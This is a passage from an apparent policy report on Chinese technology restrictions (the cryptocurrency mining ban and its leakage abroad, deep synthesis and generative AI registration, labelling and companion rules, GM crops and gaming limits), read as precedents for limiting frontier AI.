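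The figure is plausible. Cambridge researchers estimate that Bitcoin mining worldwide used about 89,000 GWh in 2021. If half of that mining took place in China, it would have used about 3,700 GWh a month there. Mining other cryptocurrencies could account for some of the difference.

The two groups of provinces had followed similar trends before the ban, which supports the comparison. The result also changed little when George and colleagues allowed for Covid restrictions, local economic activity and the NDRC's energy warnings. But there were only four mining provinces, so another event that particularly affected them could still distort the estimate.

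Electricity use fell clearly in three of the provinces included in the average, but the ban had no measurable effect on it in Sichuan, one of the main centres of summer mining. Sichuan was the province where miners could most easily avoid the main grid. George and colleagues suggest that miners there may have used small off-grid dams, out of regulators' sight, and that the provincial government was lenient at first.

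Fossil-fuel power generation in the four mining provinces fell by an average of 953 GWh a month per province. It fell even in Yunnan, where most power is renewable. Across the four provinces, this cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 3.9 million tonnes a month, or 0.35% of China's total. Each province also sent an average of 1,679 GWh more electricity a month to the rest of the country, partly because two very large dams had just opened. A provincial government that closed its mines could therefore find other buyers for much of the power.

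### How much mining moved abroad

When a mine in Xinjiang closes, its owners can still use the rigs elsewhere. Bitcoin also makes its puzzles easier when miners leave, so the remaining miners earn more for the same work. Both encourage leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to another place or use and partly offsets the restriction.

George and colleagues used customs records to trace mining equipment leaving China. After the ban, Chinese exports of this equipment to other major mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics, almost entirely because of sales to the United States, which grew by about $34 million a month. The equipment went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Electricity use then rose by 416 GWh a month in each of the five main mining states, and old coal-fired power stations there ran for an extra 1.8 hours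 a day.

To measure leakage, they put Chinese provinces and US states into a single regression. All figures are in GWh a month.

| | Electricity use | Fossil-fuel generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in four Chinese provinces | 4 × 1,692 = 6,768 | 4 × 1,421 = 5,684 |
| Rise in five US states | 5 × 419 = 2,095 | 5 × 426 = 2,130 |
| Net fall | 4,673 | 3,554 |
| Share lost to leakage | 2,095 ÷ 6,768 = 31% | 2,130 ÷ 5,684 = 37% |

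About a third of the electricity saved in China was thus offset by extra use in the United States. The share depends on the method. The estimated fall per Chinese province is larger here than the 1,170 GWh in the first regression, which compared Chinese provinces only with each other. Dividing the separate US estimate (5 × 416 GWh) by the separate Chinese one (4 × 1,170 GWh) gives leakage of 44%. The calculation leaves out any mining that moved to Kazakhstan or elsewhere, but it would count unrelated new demand in the five US states as leakage if the controls missed it.

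Leakage looks even larger when measured by mining capacity rather than electricity. The worldwide hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, or billions of billions of guesses per second) on 27 June 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. By 21 December it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022, within eight months of the low, it set a record of 248 EH/s. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, and newer rigs make more guesses with the same electricity. The ban could still count as a success for a government that wanted cleaner air and spare electricity at home, but not as a way to reduce mining worldwide.

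### The return, and how miners hide

The best-known evidence on where mining takes place comes from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each miner who connects to it. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, several pools sent the Centre totals by country, which it used to estimate how mining was distributed worldwide. The pools covered only 32% to 38% of the network, and most had once been headquartered in China.

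Miners can hide their location by routing their connection through another country. In the Cambridge data, Germany had 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either. The detour delays each message, so another miner may claim the reward first. Most miners therefore prefer a nearby server in normal times, but a sudden ban gives them more reason to hide.

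This explains why China's reported mining, after two months at zero, jumped to 30 EH/s in September 2021, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners had never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign servers until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones again. The reported zero was probably wrong, though the fall in electricity use shows that much of the industry did close.

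Cambridge's published series ends in January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with sales of rigs and the software they run (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, behind only the United States and Russia. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%. The most recent figure, from June 2026, is 12.2% (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026).

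| Period | China's estimated share | Computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

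Worldwide mining grew so much that China's computing power for mining more than tripled between January 2022 and late 2025, even as its share fell, if the two methods of estimating it are comparable. By then, covert miners in China had almost as much computing power as miners worldwide had in January 2021.

But they used far less electricity than the old industry because rigs had become more efficient. Industry figures from late 2025 equate 100 EH/s with about 1.3 gigawatts. At that rate, 145 EH/s would need about 1.9 gigawatts, or more with older rigs, compared with the 6.4 gigawatts that the ban had saved. The energy planners had therefore kept a good part of the savings they wanted.

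Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) described the industry's return. A miner in Xinjiang, who gave only his surname, Wang, had started in late 2024 and said that new projects were under construction. Mining used electricity that the province produced but could not send elsewhere. A source at a rig maker said that some local governments short of money had built too many data centres and had spare power and computing capacity. Buyers in China accounted for 30.3% of revenue in 2024 at Canaan, the world's second-largest rig maker, up from 2.8% in 2022. Canaan gave several reasons for this growth, including US tariffs and higher Bitcoin prices.

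### Crackdowns since the return

In December 2025 miners in Xinjiang began switching off their rigs under new scrutiny from the authorities. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, relayed industry estimates that 100 EH/s had gone offline, and one claim that at least 400,000 machines had been shut down. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) used data from mining pools to put the Chinese loss at about 20 EH/s, and attributed most of the sudden drop to pools that served North America. The smaller figure fits later data better. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gave China's share as 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026, which works out at about 125 EH/s, or 20 EH/s less than the quarter before.

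In February 2026 the central bank, the NDRC and six other bodies issued a new circular with the State Council's approval, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the circular kept mining prohibited and ordered existing projects to close, so the authorities evidently still expected to find some nearly five years after the ban. The circular also forbade manufacturers to sell mining rigs inside China, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Three months earlier, Canaan had told Reuters that such sales were legal. Production for export appears to remain lawful.

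Liu Honglin, a lawyer whom Reuters interviewed in November 2025, expected the government to relax its policy because it could not stop mining completely. Instead, the government tightened it. China's estimated mining power fell by about 21% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while the worldwide total fell by about 9%. Low Bitcoin prices explain much of the worldwide decline, but Philpot attributes China's losses partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. The authorities can apparently reduce covert mining when they try, but they have not eliminated it. Between enforcement drives, it has grown when prices rose and local governments had spare electricity.

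### Mining sites and AI data centres

Inspectors enforcing a limit on frontier AI would have larger sites to look for than those policing cryptocurrency mining. The December 2025 estimates imply that one mining rig draws about three kilowatts. Each rig works independently, so a miner can divide a thousand of them among ten sheds beside small dams and lose very little. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so dividing them among distant sites slows training. A cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips draws more than 100 megawatts, including cooling, and would be very hard to run from a hidden dam.

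AI data centres are also harder to move. George and colleagues note that miners often keep rigs in containers so they can move them quickly, whereas AI companies invest in fixed infrastructure such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic links. A mine can also switch off within moments, which helps it evade inspectors. AI data centres cannot yet shut down that quickly, according to a Luxor executive quoted by Philpot.

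But even if the building cannot move, a company barred from training a model in one country could rent chips in another, just as miners shipped their rigs to Texas. Operators can also switch AI chips between tasks. George and colleagues measured this kind of leakage when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022. Its miners had used graphics chips, the same general type that trains AI models, and many switched them to other currencies almost immediately. The computing power that moved equalled about 30% of what Ethereum had used. Bitcoin rigs can do little except mine, so an inspector who finds one knows what it is for. An AI chip could be used to train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, with little difference in electricity use.

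Cutting off electricity is a poor way to enforce a limit on what AI companies train, because it would stop their permitted services along with the forbidden training. Disconnecting cryptocurrency mines, by contrast, did not deprive the public of any service.

Mining and AI differ most in their value to the officials who would have to restrict them. The 2021 notice called mining economically useless and told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, which the state wanted to promote. Closing a mine helped a province meet its energy targets and freed electricity for other customers. An AI data centre can bring investment and prestige, and local governments have been building them faster than they can fill them. Xiao Yi had to pass off a mine as a cloud-computing company, but a local official protecting a forbidden training run would already have a real AI data centre to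 show inspectors.

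## Deep synthesis: registration, labelling and duties on platforms

Chinese authorities let companies offer deep synthesis to the public if they meet certain conditions, and have never tried to stop it as they tried to stop cryptocurrency mining. Most of the conditions apply to use, though a few also affect development. The conditions are the closest precedent in China for a limit on frontier AI, because they apply to the companies that build the country's most capable models and let regulators delay a product's release.

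### From a swapped face to a national rule

The CAC was worried about algorithms before it turned to faked videos. Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which also created TikTok, chose stories to suit each reader. Sheehan argues that this weakened the Party's control over which news people saw. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The CAC could therefore restrict apps through app stores before China had any rules specific to AI.

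Face-swapping became a public issue in February 2019, when someone calling himself "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress with another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread quickly, and he withdrew it within two days and apologised. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Critics warned that it threatened users' privacy and would help spread false information. In November the CAC and two other bodies banned using deep learning, the technique behind such apps, to create or spread fake news, and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao. They were vague about which products they covered and what a label should look like.

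In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named deepfakes among the internet problems that needed new law. The CAC's legal bureau appears to have led the drafting of the deep synthesis rules. The CAC published a draft in January 2022 and signed the final version with the industry and police ministries on 25 November that year.

The companies that persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" may have got more regulation than they wanted. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, proposed the term in a 2020 report that stressed the technology's uses in entertainment, education and health care. Regulators adopted the term's broad meaning too, so their rule covers computer-written text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces. That scope already included chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT, five days after the rule was signed.

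### One app's path through the rules

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023 and apply to anyone who uses deep synthesis to provide an online information service in China. They ban anyone from using such a service to spread information that the law prohibits, endanger national security, damage the country's image or disrupt social order. Providers and users may not produce fake news, and nobody may remove or hide the labels on synthetic content. The bans are worded so broadly that a satirical video of a Chinese leader could probably break several of them.

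The remaining duties are conditions. For example, a company launching an app that puts people's faces into film scenes must assess the app's security, either itself or through a specialist organisation, because the app edits faces.

The company must also register its algorithm with the CAC if the app could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies seem to have interpreted this test broadly. For example, early registrations under the same test included an app that recommended parenting tips. The company has ten working days after launch to register, so under the written rules it can open to the public first. On the form, the company must give the algorithm's name, type and purpose, and a report on its security. Sheehan found in a CAC user manual that companies must also list the datasets they trained the algorithm on and disclose whether the input data contain biometric or identity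 information. The public can see only a small part of this information. If another firm supplies the underlying technology, that firm must register too, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of China's AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

App stores have to check that the company has completed its assessment and registration. If it has not, a store can refuse to list the app, suspend it or remove it. Regulators can therefore reach thousands of small developers through a few large companies. A developer could still avoid the check by offering the same service on a website.

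Users must prove their identity, for example with a phone number or an identity card, before publishing anything through the service. If they want to edit someone else's face, the service must remind them to inform that person and obtain separate consent, but it does not have to verify that they did.

The company must check both what users upload and what the app produces, using software or human reviewers. It keeps a library of the features of illegal and harmful material to compare this content against. When it finds a violation, it must keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, which can mean warning them or closing their account. If people use the app to spread a false story, the company must also publish a correction.

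Each finished video needs a technical mark that does not interfere with viewing. It also needs a conspicuous label if it might mislead the public, a rule the Provisions apply to services including face swapping, voice imitation and chatbot conversation. If inspectors find a serious security risk, they can order the company to stop registering users, suspend updates or shut down the affected service until it fixes the problem.

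The Provisions set no fines of their own. They leave punishment to existing laws, including the criminal law for serious cases.

### How registration became an approval

In July 2023 the CAC and other regulators issued interim measures for generative AI. The measures applied to services for the public and exempted research that a company does not release. They did not formally change the registration process, but officials began to withhold registration until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Sheehan compares this to a licensing system. Companies that could once register after launch now had to wait for the CAC's agreement before launching.

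At first, companies and officials decided what counted as safe case by case. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published draft tests. Each dataset used in training had to contain less than 4% objectionable material. More than 90% of a model's answers to questions on sensitive subjects, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer such questions. These tests measure what a model tells the public, not how powerful it is.

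Regulators began with little technical expertise. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAC officials at one meeting showed little understanding of ByteDance's algorithms, and that company staff had to explain them with metaphors. The CAC relies heavily on outside experts, and it has since gained several years of experience with companies' models. But judging whether a model could help design a weapon or automate AI research would require different skills from judging whether an answer about politics is acceptable, which is close to the CAC's old job of policing online content.

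The process now covers most kinds of public AI service. A company that offers its own model must register it nationally with the CAC. A company whose app only connects to a model already on the national register can use a simpler local procedure. Foreign companies must register too. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported that seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, completed registration in July 2026.

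The number of registered generative AI services has grown quickly, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's latest notice of registered services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services registered nationally | 302 | 748 | 1,245 |
| Apps registered locally | 105 | 435 | 955 |

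The 2024 figures are MLex's totals for the end of 2025 minus the additions it reports for that year. The table excludes registrations of deep synthesis algorithms, which are a separate requirement.

Local governments have reasons to help companies register their models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts the city's share at 30% of the country's registered models, a lead the government advertises. The city had 216 registered models by February 2026. Its officials had begun guiding applicants individually and had cut the average registration time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials who guide companies through a safety check are therefore also competing with other cities to get more models approved.

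### Visible and hidden labels

The Provisions required labels but gave little detail about them, and cropping or copying a video can easily remove its label. The CAC and three other bodies issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* in March 2025, and they took effect that September. The measures require both a visible label, which uses text, sound or a graphic that people can easily notice, and a hidden label in the file's data that software can read.

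The measures also require social media platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected synthetic. A video can therefore be labelled even if the person who made it wanted to hide its origin.

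This works best when the video comes from a company that follows the rules. Someone who generates a video with a model on a personal computer can leave out both labels, and the platform must then rely on detection software. The measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, though the provider must keep a record of the user for at least six months. This helps film studios and advertisers, but it also gives a dishonest user a lawful way to obtain a file without a visible label.

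### Companions and the ban on virtual relationships for minors

The newest rules cover how an AI system treats its users as well as what it produces. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. In *Love, Simulated*, Roeingh (2026) calls them the world's first national rules specifically for such services, which people often use as virtual friends or partners.

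The market was already worth an estimated 50 billion yuan in 2025. A survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces had found that over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI. Some observers also connect the rules to China's falling birth rate, because officials fear that young people will choose virtual partners over real ones.

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or other close virtual relationships, even with parental consent. They need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must also have a mode for minors that limits their time and spending, and take effective steps to identify minors.

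Adults may still have virtual partners, but providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and must not obstruct them when they try to leave. If a user talks about suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service needs a security assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

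Large companies reacted before regulators had punished anyone under the measures. Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, and Alibaba closed the one in Qianwen on 15 July. ByteDance removed companions from Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, and gave people until 15 October to move their data to its Maoxiang app. Users publicly mourned characters they had talked to for years, including some modelled on dead relatives.

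These companies went further than the ban required by withdrawing the features from adults too. Roeingh notes that the rules leave "sustained emotional interaction" vague, so providers had to decide for themselves when an ordinary assistant counted as a companion. Closing the feature was a safe choice for a company whose main business lay elsewhere. The fines alone were unlikely to have forced it to do so, since they run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and reach 200,000 yuan only when a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would hurt a company with hundreds of millions of users far more.

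The protection of minors looks weaker in the services that remain. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the company "may" check a user's age, and users can switch on the mode for minors just by declaring their age. Where a service does check identity cards, children can borrow an adult's. ByteDance took companions out of its main chatbot but kept them in Maoxiang, where age checks are loose. The business also continues elsewhere, and the CAC approved one new companion service in September and October 2026.

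### What the campaigns removed

Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns, which are short, intense drives ordered from above, with targets and inspections, followed by a return to routine. The CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI in April 2026. The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them, including those that had failed to register models, filtered content poorly or left out labels. Xinhua published the results in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign then turned to harmful content and the accounts that spread it, and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives the results.

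| | Results to early July 2026 | Results to early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | AI products and their providers | Harmful AI content and its publishers |
| Items of content removed | over 6 million | over 5.6 million |
| Accounts punished | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| Products dealt with | over 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents | over 2,400 websites and apps |

The officials' examples show how broadly the CAC interprets abuse. Some accounts had invented scenes of disasters and rescues, or used the faces and voices of public figures to sell goods. Others had made violent cartoons for children or used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with vulgar plots. When owners refused to fix their products, regulators issued warnings or fines, or removed or closed the products, but the published results give no total for fines.

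In the early months of the campaign, officials also removed nine open-source datasets. This was unusual because developers use datasets to build AI systems, whereas nearly everything else in the campaign concerned products or content that the public could already see. It suggests that regulators can intervene during development when they want to, though nine datasets are very few compared with 14,000 products.

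These figures measure what officials and companies did, not how well companies comply. Removals could rise because enforcement improved, violations became more common, or officials set higher targets. The fall in products and the rise in accounts probably reflect the change in enforcement focus. Without knowing how much AI content people posted, nobody can tell whether the 11.6 million removals covered most violations or very few.

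Other details suggest that compliance was patchy. The campaign targeted missing labels seven months after the labelling rules took effect. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a separate crackdown in February 2026 on false information spread without AI labels. App stores had been responsible for checking the registration of deep synthesis apps since January 2023, yet Xinhua presented Huawei's new special check on registration and labels as an achievement of the 2026 campaign. Unregistered models were also still common enough to be one of the campaign's main targets.

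To check the labels independently, auditors would need to take a random sample of posts from the main platforms, identify all the AI-made ones, and count how many were labelled. They could also upload unlabelled AI videos and see how many the platforms caught. Official removal counts cannot replace such an audit because they include only the violations that somebody found. The closure of the companion services is stronger evidence of compliance, since anyone who used Doubao or Qianwen could see that the feature had gone.

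### Control over release and growth in capability

This history can be read as evidence that China can bind AI companies before they release a product. The CAC turned registration from a simple form into an approval process without changing the text of the rules. Apple had to register like everyone else. Three of the country's largest technology companies gave up a popular feature by the time the companion rules took effect. Few governments have this much influence over what AI companies offer the public.

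The growth in registrations partly supports this. The national total rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, so hundreds of companies evidently accept the process as part of doing business. But this mostly shows that regulators can impose conditions that companies can meet. A limit on frontier AI would require regulators to refuse a model that its developer had already paid to train, and to keep refusing while foreign competitors released similar ones. The CAC's notices list the services it has approved, but to judge how firmly it can refuse, outsiders would need to know how many companies it had turned away and whether any of them were important.

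Another interpretation is that the rules manage content and leave the technology free to advance. Chen and Xu point out that Chinese regulators adapted the identity checks and content moderation they had developed for the internet to AI. The registration tests fit this view, since they examine political and social content.

China's AI industry grew quickly while the Provisions were in force. In August 2026, the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* reported an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that the industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, 40% more than the year before. The part that builds models and their software frameworks grew by 189%, to about 84 billion yuan.

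The figures show that the rules did not stop the industry's growth, but not whether they slowed it. George and colleagues could compare provinces with and without cryptocurrency mines, but there is no comparable case of China without AI rules to show how fast the industry would otherwise have grown. The business of applying AI, which is most exposed to the rules on public services, grew by only 22%. That might reflect the burden of compliance, but it might equally be because this was already the largest part of the industry, with 55% of the total, and included many products that have nothing to do with chatbots or synthetic video.

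China's open models are clearer evidence that regulators have not tried to contain capability. Many Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and run. By July 2026 people around the world had downloaded them more than 10 billion times, according to the same weekly, which reported the figure alongside a government press conference on support for open-source software. A user abroad can run such a model without proving their identity, filtering its answers or labelling what it makes. Foreign downloads matter much less to a government worried about what people in China see than to one worried mainly about what the models can do, which would have had good reason to restrict their publication.

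The companion rules are the best evidence that these regulations go beyond content control. They restrict how a system behaves over months of conversation, even if no single message is objectionable, and they led companies to withdraw a profitable kind of product. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent kept the models behind their companions and could keep improving them. The authorities have shown that they can control what AI companies release to the public in China, but they have mostly not restricted what those companies build. If the CAC refused to register a powerful model, the rules on public services would still allow its developer to train it and use it internally.

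## Crops, games and automated driving: restrictions that were loosened or revised

The restrictions on germline editing, cryptocurrency mining and deep synthesis are still in force, although covert mining has returned. They are therefore poor evidence of what happens when a restriction starts to conflict with something else the government wants. Genetically modified (GM) crops, online games and automated driving are better test cases because Chinese authorities changed course on each.

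### Corn and soybeans

Chinese farmers have legally grown GM cotton since 1997 and GM papaya since 2006. In 2008 the government began a research programme on GM crops worth more than 20 billion yuan, and the next year the agriculture ministry certified two kinds of GM rice and one of GM corn as safe. But a company had to register its variety and obtain licences before it could sell the seed, and the ministry withheld these for staple crops. The ministry limited commercial planting to cotton and papaya for about a decade, according to the South China Morning Post's *6 things to know about China's GM food development*.

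The restriction applied to planting, which is a form of use. Scientists kept their funding and ran field trials, and companies imported large quantities of GM soybeans for cooking oil and animal feed. In a 2013 speech Xi told officials to be bold in researching GM crops but cautious in introducing them, and not to let foreign companies take over the market. Many Chinese consumers distrusted GM food. By delaying, the government avoided a public argument, and it lost little as long as it could buy grain abroad.

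Some farmers planted GM crops anyway. The environmental group Greenpeace found illegal GM rice on sale in Hubei province in 2005, and European inspectors later found it in food imported from China. In 2016 Greenpeace reported that 93% of its samples from cornfields in five counties of Liaoning province had tested positive for GM material. Greenpeace campaigns against GM crops and chose the counties itself, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the province. But planting was clearly hard to police, because inspectors need a laboratory test to tell GM seed from other seed.

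The government's priorities changed around 2020. China buys most of its soybeans abroad, mainly from Brazil and the United States, and a trade war had just shown that a supplier could become an adversary. In late 2020 Chinese leaders described dependence on foreign seed as a strategic weakness, and in 2021 China began pilot planting of GM corn and soybeans. South China Morning Post's *China adopts GM technology for corn, soybeans in major food security manoeuvre* attributes the later approvals to concern about self-sufficiency and notes that the public controversy continued.

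In October 2023 the agriculture ministry listed 37 GM corn and 14 GM soybean varieties for approval, and it finalised the list in December. On 25 December it licensed 26 companies to produce and sell GM seed in specific provinces, The Star's *China approves seed firms for GMO corn and soybeans* (2023) reported. Another 27 corn and three soybean varieties followed in October 2024, according to ISAAA's *MARA Issues List of GM Maize and Soybean Approved for Planting* (2024).

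At first the ministry also controlled how much farmers could plant. In its first two lists, it stated that the planted area had to follow national arrangements for commercialising the technology. S&P Global expected planting in 2024 to stay mostly within approved pilots. In April 2025 the ministry listed 97 more corn varieties and left out the statement about planted area, as the US Department of Agriculture's *New Genetically Modified Corn and Soybean Variety Registration List Published* (2025) pointed out.

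Farmers planted about 3.3 million hectares of GM corn in 2025, or 7% of the country's corn area and nearly five times as much as in 2024. The estimate comes from a market-research analyst quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *China leads Asia in its slow embrace of genetically modified crops* (2026), who said China now treats biotechnology as "a matter of national security". By comparison, American farmers had planted GM soybeans on 17% of their soybean land by 1997, a year after the first varieties went on sale, and on about 68% by 2001, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?*

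The scientific case for the safety of GM crops was much the same in 2023 as in 2009, when the ministry issued its first certificates for staple crops, but relying on imports had come to seem more dangerous. Because the government had funded research throughout, seed companies had dozens of varieties ready when it changed its mind. A restriction on use that still allows development is easy to lift, because the technology keeps improving in the meantime. The government's agriculture plan of June 2026 similarly backs gene editing for food security, as Nurmamat (2026) reports in *China's new plan to feed 1.4 billion people*.

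### Two freezes on new games

Every video game needs a licence before a company can sell it in mainland China, so regulators can stop new releases by not issuing licences. Studios may still develop games while they wait, but they cannot earn money from them at home.

The first freeze on game approvals lasted from March to December 2018. It coincided with a reorganisation in which the Communist Party's Propaganda Department took over approvals, so the freeze may have been partly an administrative accident. Fortune (2021) described the move as a sign that the Party regarded games as both a threat and a way to spread its messages.

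The second freeze lasted from August 2021 until April 2022, when regulators approved 45 games. Before the freeze, they had usually approved more than 80 a month, according to Sixth Tone. About 14,000 small gaming companies and related firms had reportedly closed by the end of 2021 (TechNode, 2022). Tencent, the largest publisher, survived easily but got no major licence until November 2022, 18 months after its last one (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022).

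The freeze ended partly because companies had responded with major changes to their business practices, and partly because it had damaged the economy. Industry sources and analysts cited both the changes and the damage in a Reuters report that Loosley (2022) passed on to a mailing list in *Psst*.

Approvals have since become routine. Regulators licensed 1,147 games in the first seven months of 2026, according to TMTPost's *7月197款游戏版号获批，年内累计发放1147个版号* (2026). That is about 164 a month, roughly twice the rate before the second freeze. They approved another 205 domestic games in November, according to Yicai's *国家新闻出版署：11月份205款国产网络游戏获批* (2026). The industry's revenue grew 12% in the first half of the year, to 188.5 billion yuan ($28.1 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Gaming Market Expands 12% to USD28 Billion in First Half* (2026).

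### Whether children played less

The limit on children's playing time has lasted longer. From November 2019, companies could let people under 18 play online games for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. From September 2021, they could let minors play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in a normal week. Players must register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

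Researchers disagree about how well the gaming limits worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed automatic records of about seven billion hours of play around the 2019 change, and later checked the 2021 change too. Three other studies used surveys. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Zhejian Wang) compared high-school students just under and just over 18. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked younger children about their habits before and after the 2021 rule. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed rural adolescents.

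| Study | Players covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues | All ages, 2.4 billion accounts | Share playing heavily in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88% after the 2019 limit |
| Wang | High-school students aged 16 to 19 | Minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or 21%, after the 2021 limit |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2,715 children, average age 10.8 | Daily play fell from 60 to 44 minutes after the 2021 limit |
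| Yang and colleagues | 459 rural adolescents | Weekly phone gaming fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who scored as addicted, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the rest |

Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They decided in advance that only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play would be meaningful. They found similar or larger increases in many other countries over the same weeks. They concluded that the most plausible explanation was that the policy was ineffective.

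But Zendle and colleagues' data did not include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Zendle and colleagues' data, total play would have fallen by only about 6% even if every child had stopped playing. Average play per account rose by about 7% over the period, which would have hidden the change. The data also came only from games built with Unity, a set of software tools popular with small developers. These developers have fewer resources than Tencent for checking ages, so children who left the big games may have moved to theirs.

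The surveys looked at minors directly, and all of them indicate that gaming fell. Wang's is the most convincing because it compares minors with students who had turned 18, who lived through the same pandemic and school closures but were free to play. The share of minors who played games at all fell by about ten percentage points, from 58% before the rule. Their study time, grades and health did not measurably improve.

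Self-reports may overstate compliance, since a child may not want to admit breaking a rule. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 93.6% of the children said they complied, yet 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, well over the legal limit. Some of that time may have been spent on offline games, which the rule does not cover. Other surveys that Wang cites found that about a third of minors had used a parent's account. Yang and colleagues list other ways around the rule, such as getting a relative to pass the face scan or buying someone else's account.

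The likeliest conclusion is that the 2021 limit reduced children's gaming substantially but left many playing for longer than the law allows.

### A draft that lasted a month

On 22 December 2023 the gaming regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, published draft rules on how games make money. The rules would have set spending limits, banned daily rewards for logging in, and barred minors from paid prize draws. Tencent's shares fell 12% that day, and shares of its rival NetEase fell almost 25%. The industry lost about $80 billion in market value, as Lim (2024) reported in *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*.

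The regulator backed down the next day, promising to "carefully study" public views, particularly on the articles on login rewards and spending, according to Fortune (2023). Two days later it approved 105 new games. Feng Shixin, who headed the publishing unit in the Party's publicity department, left his post within days. Reuters' sources said officials had removed him, while the South China Morning Post suggested that he had stepped down.

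Public comment closed on 22 January 2024, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next day. Gaming shares jumped, GamesIndustry.biz reported.

The rules were still a draft, which made them easier to abandon than rules in force. Consultation is meant to uncover problems, but most of the rules' likely effects were obvious before publication. The regulator seems to have misjudged how much economic damage its superiors would accept in a year of weak growth.

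### A ladder of permits for automated cars

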